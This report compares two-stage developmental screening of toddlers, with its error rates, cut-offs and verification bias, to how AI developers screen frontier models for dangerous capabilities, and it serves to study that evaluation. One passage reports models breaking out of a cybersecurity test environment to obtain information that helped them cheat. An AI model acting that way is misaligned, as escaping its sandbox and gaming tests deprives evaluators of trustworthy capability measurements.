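# Two-Stage Developmental Screening as a Model for Screening AI Models Before Deployment

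## How a two-stage screen works and how its errors are counted

Two-stage screening is a way to find the few members of a large group who have a condition. Everyone takes a short, cheap test, and only those whose results cross a set score go on to a long, expensive examination by experts. Paediatricians use the method to find young children with developmental disorders such as autism or intellectual disability. Companies that build AI use a similar method to decide which of their models need close testing for dangerous abilities.

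At a routine 18-month check-up, a parent can fill in the Infant Toddler Checklist, which has 24 questions and takes about five minutes to complete and two more to score. If the answers raise a concern, the doctor can refer the child for a neurodevelopmental consultation. In Ontario, this consultation takes at least 90 minutes of a physician's time with the child and family, and the fee is CAD$401.30. The figures come from *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist*, by Borkhoff, Imsirovic and colleagues (2025).

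Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first run automated tests on a newly trained frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. These tests cover general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier-level ability, staff begin a "deeper capability assessment", with adversarial testing and sometimes outside experts, to find out whether it could, for instance, significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

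Paediatric researchers have measured how often their cheap tests give wrong results, what the expert stage costs and how long families wait for it. This report examines how much of that experience applies to AI models. The comparison still needs to be tested and is not established practice.

### Surveillance, screening and evaluation

*Promoting Optimal Development* (Lipkin and Macias, 2020), which gives guidance to American paediatricians, distinguishes three activities that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. In surveillance, a clinician informally monitors a child's development over time by asking parents about their worries, noting milestones and observing the child. Screening means giving everyone in a group the same brief test to decide who needs closer examination. The American schedule sets general developmental screens at 9, 18 and 30 months. In specialist evaluation, the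 expensive stage, experts examine a flagged child in depth to work out which disorder, if any, the child has.

In practice, screening differs from surveillance in that researchers have checked the accuracy of screening tools. Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools* that milestone lists have had no such validation, and many rest on clinical opinion. Lipkin and Macias cite multiple studies in which physicians who relied on judgment alone detected developmental disorders at low rates. A screen can show that a child differs from others of the same age, but it does not provide a diagnosis.

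For AI models, the expert stage is a dangerous-capability evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that evaluators ask what a particular person could accomplish with a model, or what the model could accomplish itself. This is separate from whether the model behaves as its makers intend, since a model that does can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. The methods range from cheap to expensive. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes benchmark evaluations, which are standardised and usually automated, from red-teaming, in which testers hunt for flaws and vulnerabilities. Serious evaluations also involve elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training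 to bring out the most a model can do.

Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. It may release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, but a high or critical rating requires further review and additional protections before release. Developers set the threshold in advance so that they don't have to decide what to do after seeing a worrying score.

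A capability threshold describes what a model can do in the world. A cut-off is the test score at which a result counts as a flag, which people take as a sign that the model may be near the threshold. In Microsoft's scheme, a flag is only indirect evidence of this, because the automated tests measure general abilities that the company regards as precursors of dangerous ones. Microsoft says it intends to move towards testing the dangerous abilities more directly at this stage as evaluations mature.

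### Four possible outcomes of one test

Any test with a cut-off sorts people into four groups. Among people who have the condition, some are flagged (true positives) and some are not (false negatives, or misses). Among people who don't have it, some are flagged (false positives) and the rest are not (true negatives). To tell which group each person belongs to, researchers need a reference standard, the best available way to determine who has the condition. For developmental disorders, they often use a full diagnostic assessment.

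The usual measures of a test, which Smits (2010) sets out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* along with their relation to cost, come straight from those four groups:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly leaves unflagged. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.
- Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition.
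- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are free of the condition.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 children (2%) have a developmental disorder. A questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 of the 200 affected children and misses 20. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 unaffected children (10%). The paediatrician then has 1,160 flagged children, of whom only 180 are true cases, so the positive predictive value is 180 ÷ 1,160, or 15.5%.

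About five in six flags are wrong here, even though the questionnaire is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, because the disorder is rare. A 10% error rate among the 9,800 children without the disorder produces more flags than a 90% detection rate among the 200 who have it. If 20% of the children had the disorder, the same questionnaire would flag 1,800 children with it and 800 without it, for a positive predictive value of 69%. Only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged children have the disorder, so a parent whose child isn't flagged can be 99.8% sure that the result is right. Most of that confidence comes from the disorder's rarity, since a parent could be 98% sure without any test.

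Screens can perform worse in practice than in the example. Borkhoff and colleagues gave the Infant Toddler Checklist to the parents of 1,460 children in Toronto, and 2.6% of the children later had a neurodevelopmental consultation. The checklist's specificity was 90%, as in the example, but its sensitivity was only 40%, and 9.4% of the children it flagged later had a consultation.

### Two tests in series

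The 1,160 flagged children go to the second stage. Suppose the specialists' evaluation has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It confirms 162 of the 180 true cases and wrongly diagnoses 49 of the 980 others. That leaves 211 children with a positive result at both stages, 77% of whom are true cases, whereas most of the children flagged at the first stage were not. The specialists examine 1,160 children instead of 10,000.

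The questionnaire misses 20 of the 200 affected children and the specialists miss 18 more, so the whole procedure finds 162. Its overall sensitivity is therefore 81%, lower than that of either test alone. But overall specificity rises to 99.5%, because only 49 of the 9,800 unaffected children end up with a wrong diagnosis.

The general rule follows from the fact that a child must test positive twice. Write Se₁ and Sp₁ for the sensitivity and specificity of the first test, and Se₂ and Sp₂ for those of the second:

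Overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

Overall false-positive rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

In the example, the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the combined false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Adding a stage can therefore never raise either rate above that of the first test.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* derives equivalent formulas by assuming conditional independence, which means that among children who have the disorder, one test's result gives no information about the other's, and the same holds among children who do not have it. The assumption is common in medical research, partly because test manufacturers seldom report how their products' errors overlap with those of other tests. It is often false, but the formulas still hold exactly if Se₂ and Sp₂ are the figures for children whom the first test flagged. Accuracy figures from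 the general population may be quite wrong for that group.

Assuming that two tests make independent errors can be badly wrong. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of them tested positive again. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 would have. In many cases, whatever had put blood in the first sample was still there the second time. Taking the same test twice is an extreme case, but different tests can share errors too. For example, a shy toddler may do poorly both on a parent's questionnaire and when a stranger tests them with a set of blocks.

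Overlapping errors can greatly increase a two-stage screen's false positives. Suppose that the evaluation in the example wrongly diagnoses 5% of unaffected children in general but 20% of the unaffected children whom the questionnaire flagged. The number of final false positives then rises from 49 to 196, and the final positive predictive value drops from 77% to 45%. Overlap can also have a benefit. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when results tend to agree, the second test is more sensitive among people whom the first one flagged and less sensitive among the others. The first test has already missed many of the hard-to-detect cases, so those that remain tend to be easier to detect.

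A better second test cannot recover children missed at the first stage, because they never take it. Fanshawe and colleagues make this point about test sequences in general. In the example, flawless specialists would find 180 children instead of 162, but the 20 whom the questionnaire missed would still go undetected. If the questionnaire had the 40% sensitivity that Borkhoff and colleagues measured, about 120 of the 200 would never reach a specialist.

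Only something outside the two stages can bring such a child back: a parent's worry, a doctor's surveillance, or another screen at a later age. Lipkin and Macias recommend repeated screening for this reason. Repetition helps less when the screens share errors. In the bowel cancer data, sensitivity stayed at 90% after a second round because both rounds missed the same cancer. If their errors had been independent, the expected sensitivity would have been 99%. The second round also gave 48 more healthy people a positive result. This is thin evidence, since the data include only ten cancers, and repetition may work better for children because they develop. A language delay that no questionnaire could pick up at 9 months may be obvious at 30 months.

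### Moving the cut-off

If first-stage misses are final, an obvious remedy is to change the first test's cut-off so that it flags children more readily. *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* (Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues, 2016) separates two steps in any clinical decision: assessing the patient and deciding how much evidence is enough to act on. Changing the cut-off affects only the second step. Parents answer the same questions, but the clinic acts on weaker signs of trouble.

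Suppose the clinic lowers the questionnaire's cut-off until sensitivity reaches 98%, which reduces specificity to 75%. The specialists' accuracy does not change.

| Out of 10,000 children, 200 of them affected | Original cut-off (90% sensitive, 90% specific) | Lower cut-off (98% sensitive, 75% specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred to specialists | 1,160 | 2,646 |
| True cases among those referred | 180 (15.5%) | 196 (7.4%) |
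| Cases missed by the questionnaire | 20 | 4 |
| Cases missed by the specialists | 18 | about 20 |
| True cases found in the end | 162 | about 176 |
| Wrong diagnoses after both stages | 49 | about 123 |
| Overall sensitivity | 81% | 88% |
| Overall specificity | 99.5% | 98.8% |

Total misses fall from 38 to about 24, but specialists must evaluate 1,486 more children to find those 14 additional cases, or roughly 103 evaluations for each one. The questionnaire now misses almost no children, and most of the remaining misses occur during the specialist evaluation, so lowering the cut-off further would find very few additional cases.

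Real tests show the same trade-off. *Screening for autism spectrum disorders*, a review of European practice, reports that when researchers counted medium-risk as well as high-risk results on one autism checklist as flags, sensitivity rose from 18% to 48% and specificity fell from 99% to 87%. A weak test can therefore miss about half the cases even with a generous cut-off.

Some AI developers have rules that refer a model for further evaluation when there is doubt about the first results. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for in-depth evaluation whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". Such a rule works like a very low cut-off and can send nearly every model to the experts, which saves them little work. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the researchers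 could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment to say more. The flags alone don't show whether the tests were too imprecise or most of the models really were that capable.

### What each error costs

Choosing between two cut-offs means putting misses and needless referrals on the same scale. For a two-stage screen the expected cost has four parts:

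Expected cost = N × C₁ + R × C₂ + M × C_miss + F × C_false

N is the number of people who take the first test and R the number who go on to the second. M is the number of cases missed at either stage, and F the number of people who wrongly test positive at both. Each C is the cost of one such event. The formula is a two-stage version of the one Smits gives for a single test, with the benefits of correct decisions counted as part of the costs of wrong ones.

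A needless specialist evaluation counts under R even when it ends well. The harms of a miss are harder to see because the family believes all is fine. *Should We Consider Alternatives to Universal Well-Child Behavioral-Developmental Screening?* lists a false sense of security, late treatment, preventable complications and higher spending later.

The lower cut-off leads to 1,486 more evaluations and about 74 more wrong diagnoses than the higher one, and it avoids about 14 misses. By the formula, it is worth choosing if one miss is worse than about 103 evaluations and five wrong diagnoses combined. At Ontario's fee, the evaluations alone cost about CAD$41,000 per additional child found. Many people would think that a fair price for catching a serious disorder years earlier, but that holds only if the specialists have 1,486 free appointments.

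Prevalence moves the answer a great deal. If 20% of the children had the disorder, each extra case would cost only about nine evaluations, with the same two cut-offs and the same tests. There is a general rule behind this, due to the researcher Metz and applied to liver disease in *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*. Plot a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. The best cut-off lies where the slope of the curve equals

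(H ÷ B) × (1 − P) ÷ P

where P is the prevalence, H the harm of flagging someone without the condition and B the benefit of flagging someone who has it. For the first of two stages, H is the cost of an evaluation plus the chance that it ends in a wrong diagnosis times the cost of that diagnosis. B is the cost of a miss times the second test's sensitivity, less the cost of the evaluation. The last factor in the rule is 49 at a prevalence of 2% and 4 at a prevalence of 20%. A steep slope belongs to a strict cut-off, so rarity argues for flagging fewer people and a terrible cost of missing someone argues for flagging more.

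Researchers who want to avoid such judgments often pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Smits shows that this only hides the judgment, because the index gives a miss a weight relative to a false alarm that depends on the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, it treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms, regardless of what the doctor or the family thinks. In the example, the index favours the original cut-off, 0.80 to 0.73.

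When nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a missed case, planners can set a minimum detection rate instead. *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of First Trimester Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening for Fetal Trisomies* looked for the cheapest set of cut-offs that would let a staged programme of prenatal tests detect at least as many affected pregnancies as the existing programme. This method seems better suited to AI models than a full costing, because the cost of releasing a model that could help with a weapon is close to unknowable, but planners would still need to know the detection rate to use it.

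### The cases nobody checks

The example assumes that 200 children have the disorder, but a real clinic doesn't know which children have it. It evaluates only the children it flagged and sends the rest home, so it can't tell the 20 children it missed from the 8,820 who are well.

If the specialists never err and confirm 180 cases among the 1,160 flagged children, the positive predictive value is 15.5%. Sensitivity is 180 ÷ (180 + m), where m is the number of missed cases, which the clinic's records don't show. Sensitivity is 90% if m is 20, but only 50% if m is 180. Specificity is about 90% either way. When a condition is rare, a clinic can estimate its false-positive rate fairly well from the number of flags, even without knowing m.

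Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It is most deceptive when a few unflagged people do get the reference test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical case in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Surgeons biopsy 75 of these 100 patients and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found suggest about 50 in that whole group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The corrected sensitivity is therefore about 67 of 117, or 57%.

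The corrected sensitivity is unstable because the correction multiplies a very small number. With 2 cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of 5, it would be 77%; with 1, it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of cervical cancer screening with a corrected sensitivity of 100% that would have dropped to 70% if one woman's result had been different. The remedy is to give the reference test to many unflagged people, which a two-stage design is meant to avoid. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* reports that most studies of autism screening either fully evaluated unflagged children only when another test or a professional raised a concern, or just checked their medical records later. Only four studies evaluated a sample of the unflagged children.

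Borkhoff and colleagues used medical records, which helps to explain why their sensitivity is so low. Ontario has a single public insurer, so they could follow all 1,460 children, flagged or not, for an average of six and a half years. Of the 38 who had a neurodevelopmental consultation, 23 had passed the checklist. Parents and doctors did not see the checklist results, so a flag could not have caused a referral. The reference standard is weak because a consultation shows only that a doctor was concerned, and children whose difficulties nobody noticed are counted as having none. With only 38 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 24% and 57%.

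A developer that gives expert testing only to flagged models has the same blind spot, and a further difficulty with the expert tests themselves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, set it out mathematically. They place danger on a single scale, on which a model has a true level y_t, and assume that a model fails every test above its level. The hardest test it passes is then a lower bound on its ability. A function r describes how well the available tests cover each part of the scale, and the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold y* is

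1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

The chance that evaluators notice a model has crossed the threshold is zero at the threshold and grows as the model moves past it. With r constant at 2 per unit of the scale, they would notice a model half a unit beyond the threshold 63% of the time and a model one unit beyond it 86% of the time. The delay before they notice is longer where tests are sparse.

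The assumption that no model passes a test above its level is a simplification. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and obtained information that helped them cheat. A high score on that evaluation is hard to interpret, even if the break-in was itself evidence of hacking ability. The method is also inherently open to the opposite error. When a model fails a hard test, evaluators cannot be sure whether it lacks the ability or their elicitation was too weak to bring it out. A developer who did send a sample of unflagged models to the experts would therefore get only a minimum count of the ones its automated tests had missed.

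## General questionnaires at fixed ages: the ASQ-3 and PEDS

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that paediatricians screen the development of every young child. It once wanted a screening test at every check-up, but in 2006 it switched to screening at fixed ages, with surveillance at every visit. Lipkin and Macias kept that design in their 2020 guidance. In the academy's surveys, paediatricians reported screening rates of 23% in 2002, 45% in 2009 and 63% in 2016. They still name lack of time and poor payment as obstacles.

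### Why 9, 18 and 30 months

Doctors can look for different things at each age. At 9 months, they can check how a baby moves, sees and hears, and early communication such as gestures begins to appear. By 18 months, delays in language and hand use are often evident, and effective treatments exist for children that young. The 30-month screen can pick up subtler problems with movement, language and thinking. It also comes shortly before the third birthday, when American children move from early-intervention programmes to services run by schools. Doctors use a separate questionnaire for autism at 18 and 24 months. For children of 4 or 5, Lipkin and Macias found too little evidence to recommend screening everyone, so they advise close surveillance, with a screening test only if there is a concern.

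Lipkin and Macias report that, without routine screening, at least half of children with developmental or behavioural disorders reach kindergarten undetected. When a child passes a screen, they advise doctors to tell the parents only that the risk is low "at this time", because delays in later skills may still appear. A concern at any visit justifies an extra screen. If the child passes that screen but the concern remains, the doctor should bring the family back early.

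Follow-up studies support this caution. *Measuring child development at the 2–2½-year health and development review in England* (Lysons, Mendez Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the Ages & Stages Questionnaires, third edition (ASQ-3), a widely used set of forms that parents fill in. In one study it covers, by Rubio-Codina and Grantham-McGregor, communication scores at 19 to 30 months had correlations of only about 0.2 with IQ and school achievement at age 4, which means they accounted for less than 5% of the differences between children. Charkaluk and colleagues had better results with older children. Their cut-off at 36 months caught 77% of the children whose IQ was below 85 at age five and a half, but it also flagged about a third of the children with higher IQs.

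### How the ASQ-3 works

The ASQ-3 consists of 21 questionnaires for different ages between 1 and 66 months. Each has 30 scored questions, six in each of five areas of development, or domains: communication, gross motor skills (such as walking), fine motor skills (such as picking up small objects), problem solving, and personal-social skills (such as feeding oneself). An additional unscored section covers the parents' general concerns.

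According to the *ASQ-3 Technical Report* (Squires, Twombly and colleagues, 2009), the developers looked for skills that parents could easily observe at home and kept the wording of the questions to about a fifth-grade reading level. To control the difficulty, they divided the age at which children typically show a skill by the age of the form and multiplied by 100. A skill typical of 18 months therefore has a value of 75 on the 24-month form. As far as possible, each domain has two questions at about 75, two at about 85 and two at about 100.

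The developers left out harder questions because these would mainly identify children who were doing well. An early version included some, with values of 125 to 150, to find out whether parents overestimate their children. The developers found no sign that parents do and dropped those questions in 1991. Because the remaining questions are easy for the child's age, most children score near the top, and the test distinguishes well between children only at the low end.

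Parents answer each question "yes", "sometimes" or "not yet", worth 10, 5 and 0 points, so each domain is scored from 0 to 60. Scores are judged against those of other children the same age. Ages & Stages' *An Introduction to ASQ®-3* (2019) describes a norming sample of 15,138 children, whose parents completed 18,572 questionnaires and whose backgrounds resembled those of the US population. The cut-off in each domain is two standard deviations below the average. Scores between one and two standard deviations below the average fall in the monitoring zone, which the developers added in the third edition. A child in this zone does not need a referral on that score alone, but the doctor should watch that area and test it again.

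The norms are specific to narrow age bands. The 9-month and 10-month forms contain identical questions, but the 9-month form has its own cut-offs because a month changes what a baby can do. AI developers cannot compare a new frontier model with a norming sample of thousands of others the same age, and being average would not make a model safe. They have to base their cut-offs on a judgement about which abilities are dangerous.

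The 24-month-old boy in this example is invented, as are the averages and standard deviations in this table, but the scoring follows the ASQ-3 rules.

| Domain | Yes / sometimes / not yet | Score | Average (standard deviation) | Cut-off | Monitoring zone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 2 / 2 / 2 | 30 | 50 (12) | 26 | 26–38 | Monitor |
| Gross motor | 5 / 1 / 0 | 55 | 55 (8) | 39 | 39–47 | On track |
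| Fine motor | 4 / 2 / 0 | 50 | 50 (8) | 34 | 34–42 | On track |
| Problem solving | 2 / 1 / 3 | 25 | 48 (10) | 28 | 28–38 | Refer |
| Personal-social | 4 / 1 / 1 | 45 | 49 (9) | 31 | 31–40 | On track |

One score below a cut-off counts as a flag, so the doctor should refer the boy because of his problem solving. If his mother had answered "sometimes" instead of "not yet" to one of those questions, he would have scored 30 and been in the monitoring zone. A single answer can decide a referral, which is a good reason to have a monitoring zone between passing and referral.

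A child also has five chances of being flagged, one in each domain. If scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of children would fall below the cut-off in a given domain, and up to 11% in at least one. Real scores bunch near the maximum, so these figures are rough.

A clinic can reduce the number of flags by requiring low scores in two domains instead of one. The invented boy would pass under this stricter rule. *Psychometric profile of the Ages and Stages Questionnaires, Japanese translation* compares the two rules in 308 children, using a longer Japanese developmental test as the reference standard. The stricter rule raised specificity from 49% to 75% and lowered sensitivity only from 96% to 92%. Sensitivity may fall more in an ordinary clinic, because the figures imply that about a third of these children had a delay, far more than in an ordinary clinic, and their delays were severe enough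 to show up in several domains.

### Asking parents what worries them

On the Parents' Evaluation of Developmental Status (PEDS), parents report whether anything about their child's development worries them, rather than whether the child can do a specific task such as stacking blocks. The current version has the same 12 questions for all children from birth to 8 years, according to Ages & Stages' *Commonly Used Parent-Report Developmental Screening Tools* (2025).

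Some parental concerns count more than others. *Sensitivity and Specificity of Developmental Surveillance and Autism Screening* describes Australian research in which an 18-month-old was flagged if the parents had at least one concern about general learning, speaking or understanding speech, or one labelled "other". The result is a category, so a doctor can't tell from it how far a child is behind others of the same age.

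PEDS uses parents' observations, including ones that no list of skills would cover. Its weakness is that parents may not know what is normal. Lipkin and Macias warn that a child can have a serious delay even when neither the parents nor a professional is worried.

The Survey of Well-being of Young Children (SWYC) is free to use and covers more topics. It includes questions about milestones, an autism screen, and questions about behaviour and family problems such as a parent's depression or a shortage of food.

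### How often the questionnaires are right

Ages & Stages reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 85% for the ASQ-3. In the general-population studies that Lysons and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity was lower, at 23% to 77% for mild to moderate delay and 33% to 62% for severe delay. Specificity ranged from 68% to 97%. Sensitivity for severe delay was much higher, at 71% to 100%, among children already at high risk, such as those born very small.

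The publisher's figure may be high partly because of which children its researchers tested, since any screen looks better in a group with many obvious cases. The publisher also has an interest in the result. Jane Squires, who helped develop the questionnaires, receives royalties from them, according to a disclosure in a paper she wrote with Zubler and colleagues.

Comparisons between questionnaires are hard to trust when their results come from different studies. In *Comparative Accuracy of Developmental Screening Questionnaires* (2020), Sheldrick, Marakovitz and colleagues tested three questionnaires on the same children. They recruited 1,495 families in the waiting rooms of ten paediatric practices in eastern Massachusetts, and parents filled in the ASQ-3, PEDS and the SWYC's milestone questions in varying order. The researchers then invited every child flagged by at least one questionnaire,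 and a random tenth of the rest, for full developmental testing.

The reference standard was the Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development for children up to 42 months and the Differential Ability Scales for older ones. An examiner gives these tests directly to the child, and the average score is 100. The researchers called a score of 80 to 89 a mild delay, 70 to 79 moderate and below 70 severe.

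| | ASQ-3 | PEDS | SWYC Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children: specificity | 89% | 80% | 89% |
| Younger children: sensitivity to severe delay | 70% or less | 79% | 74% |
| Older children: specificity | 92% | 74% | 71% |
| Older children: sensitivity to mild delay | 24% | 62% | 55% |
| Older children: sensitivity to severe delay | 70% or less | 78% | 70% or less |

Later accounts of this study give different figures for the ASQ-3's sensitivity to severe delay in the younger group. *Survey of Well-being of Young Children*, which describes a project to introduce the SWYC, reports 60%, while the review by Lysons and colleagues reports 41%.

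None of the three was best overall. Among older children, PEDS found 62% of mild delays and the ASQ-3 only 24%, but PEDS also flagged 26% of the children without a delay, compared with 8% for the ASQ-3. A clinic choosing between them is largely choosing between missing more delays and flagging more children without one. The choice also affects which children are flagged, because only 35% to 60% of those flagged on one questionnaire were also flagged on a second. All three were more sensitive when the researchers also considered parents' concerns, which suggests that doctors who use a standardised test should still ask about those concerns.

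Sheldrick and colleagues avoided the worst of the verification bias that affects ordinary clinics by testing some unflagged children. But each unflagged child they invited represented about ten, which made the estimates imprecise. PEDS's sensitivity to severe delay in older children, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 94%. Lysons and colleagues also note that the version of the Bayley used as the reference standard tends to underestimate mild to moderate delay, so some apparent false alarms may have been real cases.

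### Whether screening changes what happens next

A fairly accurate test may still find only children whom the doctor would have identified anyway. Guevara, Gerdes and colleagues (2013) investigated this in *Effectiveness of Developmental Screening in an Urban Setting*, a randomised trial of 2,103 children under 30 months at four urban practices. Most were African-American and from families with incomes below $30,000. Two groups were screened with the previous edition of the ASQ and an autism checklist, one with help from office staff and one without. In the third group, doctors relied on surveillance with age-appropriate milestones.

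| Share of children | Screening with staff help | Screening without staff help | Surveillance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified with a delay | 23.0% | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Referred to early intervention | 19.9% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
| Eligible for early intervention | 7.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Screening roughly doubled the number of children who qualified for publicly funded help, and they reached each step sooner. It did not lower the share of referred children who qualified, which was about three in ten in the surveillance group and slightly higher in the screening groups. Screening led to about two or three additional referrals for each additional eligible child.

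Staff help seems to have increased referrals after the test, from 65 to 87 for every 100 children identified. *Developmental screening in urban primary care is feasible but insufficient*, from PolicyLab, the research institute that publicised the trial, stresses that a screen does not guarantee a child appropriate services, or even a referral.

The trial followed children only until their eligibility for services was determined, so it did not measure whether they later talked, learned or coped better. This missing evidence is central to a long dispute over whether to screen all children.

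### The dispute over benefit

Health planners still judge screening programmes by ten principles that Wilson and Jungner set out for the World Health Organization in 1968. The condition should be an important problem, with a recognisable early stage and a course that doctors understand. There should be a suitable test that people find acceptable, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and the search for cases should be ongoing.

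Developmental delay is clearly important, and repeated screening satisfies the last principle. The case for screening is weaker when it comes to the test, which has modest sensitivity, and the course of the condition. Wallace (2018) points out in *Universal Screening of Young Children for Developmental Disorders* that some children with delays catch up and others turn out to have lasting disabilities.

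In *Screening for Developmental Delay* (2016), the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against universal screening for children aged 1 to 4 who have no signs of delay and are not at high risk, and whose parents and doctors have no concerns. For everyone else, it wants doctors to stay alert and investigate. The task force had found no controlled study in which screening improved children's health. The trial by Guevara and colleagues found that screening led to more referrals, but the task force did not accept this as proof of better lives. In a Dutch trial, which the task force rated as low quality, screening toddlers for language delay made practically no difference to how many affected children later repeated a school year.

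The task force found some evidence that treatment works, from small trials of language therapy and trials of intensive therapy for autism. But these trials involved children with known problems, and a delay found only by a questionnaire may be milder and pass without treatment. By the task force's count, the ASQ wrongly flagged 16% to 22% of children without a delay, and PEDS wrongly flagged 36%. The task force feared that these false alarms would worry parents and take specialists' time from children who clearly needed it. It called its recommendation strong even though it rated the evidence as low quality.

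The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel with a similar job, reviewed screening for autism and for speech and language disorders at about the same time and found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against it. Wallace traces the disagreement with paediatricians to different standards of proof. Both task forces work from systematic reviews and give most weight to randomised trials that follow screened and unscreened children long enough to compare how they fare. The academy based its 2006 schedule on expert consensus.

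In reply to the American panel, Lipkin and Macias argue that doctors should keep screening while researchers fill the gaps. They cite reports that early, intensive treatment benefits children with autism, and they note that federal law already entitles children with disabilities to early services. Wallace adds several meta-analyses in which treatment improved children's development, but none of them include information on how the children came to be treated, so they don't resolve the Canadian objection.

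Both sides accept that sound surveillance is essential, but they disagree about whether to add a test. The trial by Guevara and colleagues supports adding one, because surveillance alone found only about half as many eligible children. We still don't know whether the missed children were worse off as a result, and a trial to find out would have to last for years. Where waiting lists are long, I'd put more weight on the Canadian concern about specialists' time, since extra referrals then delay help for children with obvious needs.

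Positions have changed little since then. In January 2024, the US task force again found the evidence on speech and language screening insufficient. *Approach to Developmental Screening and Surveillance in Young Children* (Koopman, Fiore and Thiele, 2025) advises family physicians to use their own judgement about universal screening and gives the evidence for it the lowest of three grades. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommended universal screening on a page it updated in May 2026.

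In England, health visiting teams use the ASQ-3 at a review for all children aged 2 to 2½, but the government wants the scores for population statistics and does not recommend the questionnaire as a screen. One reason is that nobody has established norms for British children, so the American cut-offs may be wrong for them. Lysons and colleagues report that many practitioners use the questionnaire to screen individual children anyway. In their earlier focus groups, only two of 24 practitioners knew about its statistical purpose.

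### Moving the milestones

Surveillance has cut-offs too, although they are less visible. Many milestone lists give the age at which half of children have a skill. Because the other half don't yet have it, parents and doctors tend to wait and see when a child lacks the skill at that age. Parents of children with disabilities told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, that advice to wait had delayed their child's diagnosis.

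In 2022 the CDC published new checklists in which each milestone is a skill that at least 75% of children should have by the stated age. Zubler and colleagues, who describe the revision, rejected thresholds of 85% and 90% because they judged that waiting until that many children had a skill would deny extra screening to too many children at risk. The CDC also dropped its separate lists of warning signs, because a missed milestone was now meant to prompt a closer look and possibly a screening test.

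The revision raised the share of children who should have reached a milestone by a given age from 50% to 75%. Fewer children therefore miss each milestone, so there are fewer false alarms but more delays go unnoticed. In return, doctors are supposed to act on a miss instead of waiting. The number of children flagged also depends on the length of the list, which now averages 13 milestones. If exactly 75% of children had reached each one, 25% would miss at least one if the same children missed them all, and 98% would if the misses were unrelated. The true share is probably well below 98%, since skills develop together and many milestones are reached by more than 75% of children.

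The new lists have 159 milestones, down from 216. The panel kept 94 of the old ones and moved about a third of those to a different age, usually a later one. Passing an object from hand to hand, for instance, moved from 6 months to 9 months.

These later ages drew criticism, especially from speech-language pathologists, who had no representative on the expert panel. They objected that the lists placed a vocabulary of about 50 words at 30 months, although many clinicians expect it at 24, and feared that families would seek help later. Physical therapists and others objected to the removal of crawling from the lists.

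Zubler and colleagues acknowledge that about a fifth of the milestones rest on expert opinion or existing tests rather than published data about when children reach them, and that data are scarcest for social and cognitive skills. They also acknowledge that when the lists came out, nobody had tested whether they led doctors to screen the right children or find delays earlier.

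## Autism screening with a checklist and a follow-up interview

The M-CHAT-R/F is the questionnaire that doctors use most widely to screen toddlers for autism, and the one that researchers have studied most. Its name is short for Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised with Follow-Up. Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, involves lasting difficulties with social communication, along with repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Unlike the ASQ-3 and PEDS, the M-CHAT-R/F includes a follow-up interview. When the answers raise a concern, someone without specialist training goes over them with the parent before the clinic refers the child.

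### From 20 questions to a referral

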